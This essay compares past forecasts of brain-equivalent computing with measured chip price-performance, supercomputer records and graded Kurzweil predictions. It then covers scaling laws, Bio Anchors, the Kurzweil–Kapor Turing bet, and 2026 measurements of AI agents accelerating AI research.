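Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, collected prices and speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, including many gaming cards. It found that 32-bit operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that part of this difference came from researchers buying better cards over time, so it considered about 2.5 years the more reliable figure.

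Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money buyers spent on them. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only Nvidia's data-center chips, 102 models from the mid-2000s to 2025. Chip speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. Prices also rose about 15 percent a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly.

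| Measurement | Years | Growth per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% a year | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% a year | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% a year | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold, best format | 2023–2025 | 49% a year | 1.7 years |

The two long-run figures for 32-bit numbers agree well, although the studies used different chips. Most of the remaining difference comes from what each study counted. The early chips in the 16-bit series had no 16-bit hardware, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used those chips' 32-bit speeds. The series therefore includes the one-time gain from switching to shorter numbers. Epoch AI tries to avoid such jumps in its recent series by multiplying each chip's speed by the length of its numbers, so doing twice as many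 operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as a gain. It also adjusts for inflation, which Del Sozzo and colleagues don't. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's figure would be 45 percent.

The recent series covers only three years. Performance per dollar rose by 6 percent a year in the first half of that period, then roughly doubled in one year when buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Because of that jump, the average depends heavily on when the series starts and ends, and Epoch AI's own range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. A long-run doubling time of about two years seems safest for AI arithmetic.

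None of these measurements comes close to the pace Kurzweil needed, which by his formula is a doubling of computing per dollar every 0.9 years in the 2020s. Epoch AI compared its GPU trend with an estimate that computing per dollar on ordinary processors had doubled every 2.3 years since 1940. By that comparison, GPUs prevented a slowdown but didn't produce the acceleration that the law of accelerating returns requires.

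### What $1,000 bought at the end of 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. A bit-operation is Epoch AI's unit, one operation multiplied by the number of bits it works on. To convert this into 16-bit operations for $1,000, we multiply by 1,000 and divide by 16:

**1.4 × 10¹² × 1,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 9 × 10¹³ operations per second**

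This average is just under Moravec's 10¹⁴, and at 49 percent growth a year it would have passed that figure in the spring of 2026. It is about 1/230 of Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ and less than a thousandth of the 1.1 × 10¹⁷ that his formula gives for 2026. Reaching 2 × 10¹⁶ takes 7.8 more doublings, so at the same rate $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2039. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate gives dates between 2036 and 2043, and the slower 2.46-year doubling time gives 2045.

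Several things could make the figure too high or too low:

- The price covers only the chip. A working computer also needs memory, a power supply, networking and a case.
- The speed is the theoretical peak. Real programs usually run well below it, often because the chip is waiting for data.
- Moravec and Kurzweil wrote in the dollars of their time. Their $1,000 would be worth about $2,000 and $1,800 at the end of 2025.
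- Dividing by 16 is slightly generous. Nvidia's newest chips run 4-bit arithmetic about three times as fast as 8-bit, when the usual rule would make it twice as fast. The bit-operations therefore overstate what these chips do with 16-bit numbers.

Nvidia's B200 provides a check on the average above. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of AI-generated content, lists the chip at $40,000 for 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is 5.6 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000, about two-thirds of the average. Google's TPU v6e provides much more computing power per dollar, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays to have it made, because Google didn't sell it to anyone else in those years.

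Moravec was thinking of a personal computer, so a consumer card may be the fairest test of his forecast. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives the output of a GeForce RTX 3090, a gaming card that many AI researchers use, as 1.1 million petaFLOP (1.1 × 10²¹ operations) in a year of continuous work, or about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per second. The card cost $1,499 when it came out in 2020, which gives 2.3 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000. The RTX 5080, launched at $999 in January 2025, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ 32-bit operations per second, and its tensor cores perform about twice as many with 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit rate reaches Moravec's 10¹⁴ at almost exactly the price he specified, although the buyer still needs the rest of the computer.

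The table shows how much these choices affect Kurzweil's date. Each row assumes 49 percent growth a year from the end of 2025.

| What $1,000 buys | Operations per second | Year it reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 2039 |
| The same, counting 4-bit operations | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2036 |
| The same, 16-bit, with $1,000 in 2001 money | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2038 |
| The same, 16-bit, if chips are half the cost of a system | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 2041 |
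| Nvidia B200, 16-bit | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 2040 |
| Google TPU v6e at production cost, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2037 |
| RTX 5080 gaming card, 16-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2038 |

The 2023 prediction was wrong under any reasonable way of counting. The caveats matter more for Moravec, whose prediction was so close that they determine whether the date for reaching his mark is 2025 or a couple of years later. Both dates are within the decade he named.

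Moravec's forecast succeeded partly by luck. From Bostrom's 1,000 MIPS in 2000 to the end of 2025, computing per $1,000 doubled about every 19 months, close to the 18 months that fits Moravec's date. But the 2000 figure is for general-purpose instructions, while the 2025 figure is for low-precision arithmetic on a specialized chip. Moravec didn't predict that change, but it suits his estimate because he based the estimate on image-filtering programs, which GPUs run very well.

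Kurzweil's prediction also looks less wrong if the budget is larger than $1,000. At the end of 2025, about $230,000 worth of chips could perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Spread over five years, that is $46,000 a year, less than many salaries. If a human-level machine would be worth buying at that price, as AI Impacts argued about the $1,000 threshold, it is reasonable to say that the economically important date had already passed.

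### Memory improved much more slowly

A brain-like computation needs memory and fast access to it, as well as operations per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues also measured memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its main memory. Bandwidth per dollar grew by less than 8 percent a year, which doubles it every nine years. At their measured rates, 16-bit arithmetic per dollar would improve about 470-fold over 18 years, and memory bandwidth per dollar only about fourfold. Memory capacity per dollar grew hardly faster than bandwidth, at 9 percent a year.

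Zanichelli and colleagues expect memory to be the main obstacle to brain emulation. If they are right, emulation's price will fall more slowly than trends in operations per second suggest.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the number of links in a large network that a computer can follow each second. The paper treats neurons as the points of the network and synapses as the links, and estimates the brain's performance at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Existing supercomputers were within a factor of ten of that, but matching the brain cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. Matching the brain's communication can cost far more than matching its arithmetic, even when the totals look similar. The estimate depends on assumptions about what counts as a link and how often a neuron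 uses it, so it is no more certain than the others.

### Kurzweil's revised estimate of the brain

Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". His evidence is that an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book came out. He put the doubling time at about sixteen months.

These two numbers are consistent, since an 11,200-fold gain is 13.5 doublings, the number expected from 18 years at that pace. By his own data, though, computing had fallen well behind the schedule in his 2001 essay. The essay's formula gives a 221,000-fold gain between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times what he reported.

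The curve has also changed shape. Kurzweil describes the graph in the new book, which runs from 1939 to 2023, as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, whereas his 2001 curve bent upward. The book review *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024) measures 52 doublings in 80 years on the new graph, or one every 18.4 months. The doubling time since 2005, sixteen months, is slightly shorter, but still much longer than the 0.9 years in the formula.

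Kurzweil's doubling time of sixteen months is also shorter than the independent measurements. One reason is that he plots the best machine of each period, while Epoch AI averages over everything people bought. Another is that the last two points on his graph are Google's TPUs. As the reviewer noted, customers could only lease these, so Kurzweil had to estimate a purchase price. By Epoch AI's figures, a TPU v6e at production cost delivers almost six times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's H100 at its market price, so the choice of price can shift the end of the curve by several years.

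At least one of the book's hardware figures seems to be wrong. Kurzweil writes that a single Google A3 virtual machine performed about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2023. Such a machine has eight H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so his number is more than 3,000 times too high. The figure would fit a cluster of about 26,000 chips.

According to the same review, Kurzweil now puts the brain at 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is Moravec's number, down from 10¹⁶ in 2005. With the lower target, $1,000 worth of chips matched a brain in about 2026, only three years after the date in Kurzweil's 2001 essay.

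Kurzweil may have good reasons for the lower estimate. On the website for his 2005 book, he had already mentioned that some estimates were a hundred times below his own. But he can't use the lower estimate to defend his old forecast, because it makes brain-equivalent computing arrive sooner without making his forecast of computing power more accurate. On the curve he published in 2001, $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2016. Real chips reached that target about ten years late, and they will reach his original, higher target about sixteen years late.

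### The supercomputer dates

Kurzweil's forecasts for supercomputers were much more accurate. In 2001 he expected them to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2010. In 2005 he wrote that they were already at 10¹⁴ and would reach 10¹⁶, his new estimate for the brain, around the end of the decade.

These dates are easy to check against the Top500 list, which ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year by how quickly they solve a very large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. This is a stricter standard than Kurzweil's simple neural calculations, but it measures actual speed instead of a theoretical peak.

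| List | Fastest computer | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | Tianhe-1A, China | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| November 2011 | K computer, Japan | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| June 2012 | Sequoia, United States | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| November 2012 | Titan, United States | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2, China | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| May 2023 | Frontier, United States | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| November 2024 | El Capitan, United States | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |

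At the end of 2010, the fastest machine had about an eighth of the speed that Kurzweil had predicted in 2001. The fastest listed machine reached 10¹⁶ in 2011, about a year later than he had forecast, and passed 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2013, about three years late. He expected IBM's Blue Gene to reach 10¹⁵ by 2005, but at the end of that year it ran at less than a third of that speed. Another IBM machine, Roadrunner, reached 10¹⁵ in 2008.

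Bostrom's forecasts from 1998 were even more accurate, partly because he gave ranges of years while Kurzweil usually gave a single year. The fastest supercomputer reached 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit reached 10¹⁷ in 2018, both within his ranges.

These forecasts had two advantages over the ones for $1,000. They looked only four to twenty years ahead, so an error in the growth rate had less time to compound. Governments could also get faster machines by spending more, whereas the $1,000 forecasts held the price fixed. Titan cost roughly $100 million in 2012. Frontier cost around $600 million, and ScienceBlog reports that it still ranked first in May 2023, with 1.194 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

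Even so, growth in supercomputer speed has slowed. Between the lists of June 2013 and November 2024, the top speed doubled about every two years, despite the larger budgets. Sandberg and Bostrom's trend had supercomputers reaching 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second by 2019, but Frontier became the first to do so in 2022.

A computer with the power of a human brain has existed since 2005 by Moravec's estimate, and since 2013 at the latest by Kurzweil's original one. Neither the 2005 machine nor the 2013 one could think, which both men would have expected without the right software.

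### How graders scored Kurzweil's wider predictions

Kurzweil has also made well over a hundred predictions about computers in daily life, medicine, the economy and war. His often-cited success rate of 86 percent comes from his own review, in which he counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, including 12 that were off by a year or two. In a different count, he got 102 out of 108, or 94 percent.

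Stuart Armstrong, who had presented the study of AI predictions at the 2012 Summit, asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions for 2009 from Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They used a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reported that nine volunteers rated 42 percent of the predictions true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

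The predictions for 2019 were less accurate. In 2020, 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgments of 105 statements from the same book. Half of the judgments were "false" and another 15 percent were "weakly false". About a quarter rated the statement true to some degree. The graders were unanimous on five statements and rated all of them false. All five were about convincing virtual reality or virtual touch, such as phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images of the other person. The graders gave their highest accuracy rating to the statement that an underclass would still exist.

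The later predictions' lower scores make sense if Kurzweil expected technology to change faster than it did, because the gap between prediction and reality would be wider after twenty years than after ten. Two of the failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true in 2020 because of the pandemic. A grader in 2021 might have marked them correct, even though Kurzweil's reasoning did not involve a pandemic.

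Both kinds of grading are open to bias. Kurzweil knows what he meant by each prediction, but he has a reputation and books to protect, and he can read a vague prediction generously. If he predicted that a device would be in common use, he may count the prediction as correct if a shop sells it, while a volunteer may want to see it in most homes.

Readers who discussed Armstrong's results pointed out that some volunteers might not know about the newest products and so mark a true prediction false. A volunteer who misunderstands a prediction will also usually mark it false, since most random statements about the future are false. But the average volunteer had no stake in the result, which is a good reason to trust the volunteers more than Kurzweil on how accurate the predictions were overall. The 12-point gap between Armstrong's two groups gives a rough idea of how much the choice of graders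 matters.

The percentage also depends on how one divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted in one sentence that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and in the next that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so the pair scores 50 percent even though the forecast was wrong and the second sentence only added an obvious qualification. Many predictions are also related. If computing power grows more slowly than Kurzweil expected, a dozen statements about what computers can do may fail together and count as a dozen errors.

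Some of Kurzweil's predictions are hard to grade, including one about hardware in 2009. He expected people to link unused computers over the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. In early 2009, Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' home computers, reached about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That was a quarter of Kurzweil's brain estimate at the time and fifty times the one he uses now. People had linked their computers as he predicted, but the capacity was a little short of his estimate at the time, so a grader could reasonably pick anything from "true" to "weakly false".

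The scores also lack a baseline. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific, but nobody had asked other people in 1999 to predict the same things. The results show that Kurzweil greatly overrates his record, but without that comparison they don't show whether he predicts better than other informed people.

One reader who had graded some of Kurzweil's earlier predictions thought he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, such as speech recognition and translation. This is only an impression, but it would be odd given his method, because hardware was the only thing he had a formula for.

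### The hardware forecasts and their outcomes

In a percentage score, a date that is one year late counts the same as one that is sixteen years late. The hardware forecasts can be compared more precisely because each includes a number. In the table, "on trend" means performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, and the dollar figures include only the price of the chips.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Expected | Outcome by December 2026 |
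|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988), $10 million supercomputer | 10¹³ | Before 2010 | Met by 2004, for about $6 million |
| Moravec (1988), $1,000 computer | 10¹³ | 2030 | About ten years early |
| Moravec (1998), $1,000 computer | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | Met in about 2026 |
| Bostrom (1998), best supercomputer | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Bostrom (1998), best supercomputer | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | Met in 2018 |
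| Kurzweil (2001), IBM's Blue Gene | 10¹⁵ | 2005 | Missed; another IBM machine reached it in 2008 |
| Kurzweil (2005), best supercomputer | 10¹⁶ | About 2010 | One year late |
| Kurzweil (2001), best supercomputer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2010 | Three years late |
| Kurzweil (1999 and 2001), $1,000 computer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2019 to 2023 | Missed; about 2039 on trend |
| Kurzweil (2005), $1,000 computer | 10¹⁷ | Early 2030s | Open; about 2043 on trend |
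| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), best supercomputer | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | Three years late |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), $1 million of ordinary computers | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | Open; about 2032 on trend |

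## 2018 to 2026: how computing power became capable AI

Neural networks supplied the software that the hardware forecasts had lacked. A neural network contains many adjustable values, called parameters. To train one on language, engineers feed it text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right tokens more likely. After training on billions or trillions of tokens, the network can write, translate and program, although nobody wrote rules for these tasks or copied a brain to learn how to do them.

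OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples of it. The two models work in much the same way, and most of the difference in ability comes from size.

### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, reported how language models' performance changes with scale. They trained many models and recorded each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, text or computing power, and some of the trends held over more than seven powers of ten. Loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

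Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and text. They fitted this formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

**loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28**

The first term is the part of text that no model can predict. The other two shrink as the model and its training data grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a company can choose a computing budget, find the best split between model size and data, and estimate the loss before it buys any chips.

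| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |

DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test the formula. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but scored 67.5 percent on a broad exam of school and professional subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.

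Kurzweil's critics had asked in 2010 and 2011 for a measured relation between hardware and the quality of software, and these laws provided one. In the terms of Armstrong's talk at the 2012 Summit, part of the problem now needed grind rather than insight. The rest still needed insight, because the formula predicts loss, and nobody knew which loss corresponds to being able to prove a theorem or run a laboratory. The laws also describe networks of a design called the transformer, which a team at Google published in 2017 and which nobody could have dated from hardware trends.

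### Training compute and running speed

The old forecasts estimated when a cheap computer would run as fast as a brain. For language models, the speed needed to run them was easier to reach than the computation needed to train them. GPT-3 performs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token, two for each parameter. At ten tokens a second, that is 3.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ for the brain. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A computer as fast as Moravec's estimate could run the model if it had enough memory, but would have needed about a hundred years to train it.

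The timing therefore depended on when somebody could afford the training, and companies got there mainly by spending more. Training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations on two gaming cards in less than a week. By Epoch AI's estimate, training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. That is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings in 13 years. Price-performance that doubles every two years accounts for six or seven of those doublings. Most of the rest came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

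Sales figures show the same thing for recent years. The next table uses Epoch AI's data on AI chip purchases to compare the first quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars.

| | Early 2023 | End of 2025 | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per quarter | $3.8 billion | $60 billion | 16-fold | 4.0 |
| Bit-operations per second per dollar | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |
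| Computing power bought per quarter | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 8.4 × 10²² | 40-fold | 5.3 |

Three quarters of the growth, counted in doublings, came from spending. That spending included chips for both training and running models, so the table shows where the industry's computing power came from, not how any one company used it.

Kurzweil based his dates on a fixed budget of $1,000. In the 1970s, Moravec had given up on a budget of billions of dollars because nobody would pay for it, but several companies spent that much in the 2020s.

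Running costs became important again around 2024, when companies began to train models to work through a problem in many steps before answering. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected the prices of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attribute about a threefold gain each year to better algorithms, considerably more than to better chips. Over the same period, the price of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and did more reasoning. On one test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per question.

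### Legg, Carlsmith and Cotra

Shane Legg, one of the DeepMind founders who spoke at the 2010 Summit, came closest to anticipating this. On his blog around 2010, and again at the end of 2011, he gave a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. He had read Kurzweil's 1999 book and accepted that computing power would keep growing exponentially. He added that the amount of data would grow too, and that both would make learning algorithms that scale well increasingly valuable. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028.

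Legg's forecast has held up better than almost any other from the Summits, and his reasons for it resemble what happened. But it was one of dozens of forecasts, so at least one was likely to be close.

The brain estimate came back in 2020, when Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the neuroscience for it and consulted more than thirty experts. One of his methods multiplied three ranges:

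- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses
- 0.1 to 1 signals per second through each
- 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal

The product is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He warned that this software might be very hard to create. His figure lies between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶. Kurzweil had assumed 200 events per second at each connection, at least 200 times Carlsmith's rate, but only one calculation per event. After 45 years, the estimates were better documented but not much more precise.

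Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 draft report known as "Bio Anchors". She changed the target from speed to total training compute. Her simplest anchor treats a human life as a training run. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations.

| Training run | Year | Operations | Multiple of the lifetime anchor |
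|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

Companies no longer publish these numbers, so the last two are outside estimates. If the trend holds, the largest runs of 2026 would use around 10²⁷ operations. At late-2025 prices, a company would need about $1.4 million worth of chips running at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations in three months, or perhaps $3.6 million worth at realistic speeds.

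The largest training runs passed the lifetime anchor in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, though Cotra had given that anchor only 5 percent of the weight because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than people. Her most demanding anchor was the computation of every nervous system in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which combined the brain's running speed with scaling laws to estimate how much training a network of that size would need. She then projected chip prices, algorithms and budgets, and estimated about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by roughly 2050. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that a median of about thirty years fairly described the foundation's view at the time. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

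The Astral Codex Ten retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges Cotra's premises "impressively correct" but says her conclusion was about twenty years too late. She was close on chip prices and the willingness to spend. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by roughly 30 percent a year, while the actual rate was closer to 200 percent, or a tripling each year.

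A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much the rate of algorithmic progress matters. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years and spending doubles every two, the effective compute of the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year when algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, and 5.6-fold when they triple every year. The faster rate reaches the same effective compute in about half the time, so a thirty-year wait shrinks to about fifteen. Cotra had fixed the main fault of the older forecasts, but algorithmic progress, the hardest quantity to measure in 2020, moved her date more than anything she knew about brains.

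### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in an essay titled *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. It begins with an imaginary conversation in 1988 with Moravec, who has just estimated the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and concluded that strong AI will arrive around 2010. (This is the date *Mind Children* gives for supercomputers, not for personal computers.)

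Yudkowsky objected that brains and AI programs use computation in different ways, so knowing how much one needs doesn't help estimate how much the other needs. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would use that figure to predict when AI will arrive. The compute an AI needs keeps falling as its designers learn more. To predict when the available compute will be enough, a forecaster has to know how that requirement will change over time, which can't be learned from biology. He also noted that forecasts of this kind tend to place AI about thirty years in the future, and he thought 2050 was probably too late.

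Yudkowsky's comparison with watts goes too far. Giving a program more electricity doesn't improve it, but the scaling laws show that giving a network more training compute does, at a measurable rate. His argument that computation can be used in different ways is stronger. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. A network can perform about as many operations as a person and still need over ten thousand times as much language. If the two learn language differently, it may be a coincidence that capable language models appeared soon after the largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations.

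Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that he had never relied on the report for a particular year. He valued it as a rough bound, since it made transformative AI look more likely than not within the century even on pessimistic assumptions. This is a reasonable use of the method, but it doesn't provide the date that Moravec and Kurzweil wanted. People kept the method's projections of compute but dropped its comparison with the brain. For example, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, used Cotra's projections but replaced her biological anchors with his own estimate of what AI would require. His dates were much earlier than hers.

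### Kurzweil's bet on 2029

Kurzweil's test for human-level AI was the Turing test. In 2005, as AI Impacts summarizes his forecast, he expected computers to pass it by the end of the 2020s. In 2002 he had already bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass by 2029. The $20,000 stake in *Bet 1* on the Long Bets website will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kapor argued that people draw on bodies, emotions and a lifetime of experience, and that a machine without them would fail the test.

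The two men agreed on a demanding test. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*, three judges each interview a computer and three people online, spending two hours with each candidate. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of conversation, and a session includes at least three trials. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer has to do at least as well as two of the three people.

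In an easier version of the Turing test in 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of its judges in five-minute chats that it was human. Kurzweil found it lacking and said he expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He seems to have held his own side to the same standard. In the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he kept to his prediction of 2029 but doubted that a 15-minute test would be enough.

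The best-known experiment is a March 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. They recruited 284 people, some students and the rest from an online panel, who played 1,023 games. In each game an interrogator had two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the person. An interrogator guessing at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

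| System | Instructions | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a shy young person who knows internet culture | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | The same | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people. Without the persona, its score fell by half, so much of what the test measured was the skill of seeming ordinary. Each side sent only a handful of messages in an average game. The games lasted five minutes, as Alan Turing had imagined in 1950, which makes this a fair version of his test. The result is little evidence of how a model would do on Kapor's test, where two-hour interviews leave a judge time to teach the candidate something new or return to an earlier answer.

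By the end of that year, OpenAI had written in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that the popular idea of the Turing test "went whooshing by" while daily life mostly carried on. The formal bet has three years left. To pass, a model that knows far more than any person and answers in seconds has to hide those abilities, and companies have little reason to train one to do that. Kurzweil could lose the bet because nobody built a machine to pass the test.

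Conversation also became a less interesting measure of AI once models could do work. By late 2026, AI companies were recording how much of their own research AI agents could complete. These records were the first direct evidence on a question that Good had raised in 1965 and nobody could measure during the Summit years.

### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did best at monitoring training runs (79 percent) and worst at writing the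 code that serves models to users (25 percent). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing in a day.

The success rate doubled in seven months, but it doesn't measure how quickly researchers make discoveries. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so the mix of tasks may have changed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, about an earlier set of OpenAI figures, that running agents 3.1 times as much doesn't necessarily produce 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the available computing power had grown too, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the agents. eWeek also reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

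The writer Ramez Naam sees these numbers as a serious problem for forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Many of these forecasts extrapolate a chart of the length of benchmark tasks that AI can complete, made by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that on this trend the best models should have managed 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by September. His central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, at the same reliability, is about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter, and his estimate from Google's data is about 9 minutes.

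Naam's comparison is useful because benchmarks favor tasks that a program can grade, and real work is messier. The size of the gap is less certain. Some real tasks may be impossible as stated, which would make 80 percent hard to reach even for an excellent agent. An agent that succeeds half the time can also be very useful to a researcher if its results are quick to check.

METR tried to measure the effect on progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic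 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main evidence, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.8-fold. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so the old hardware trend can't explain the change.

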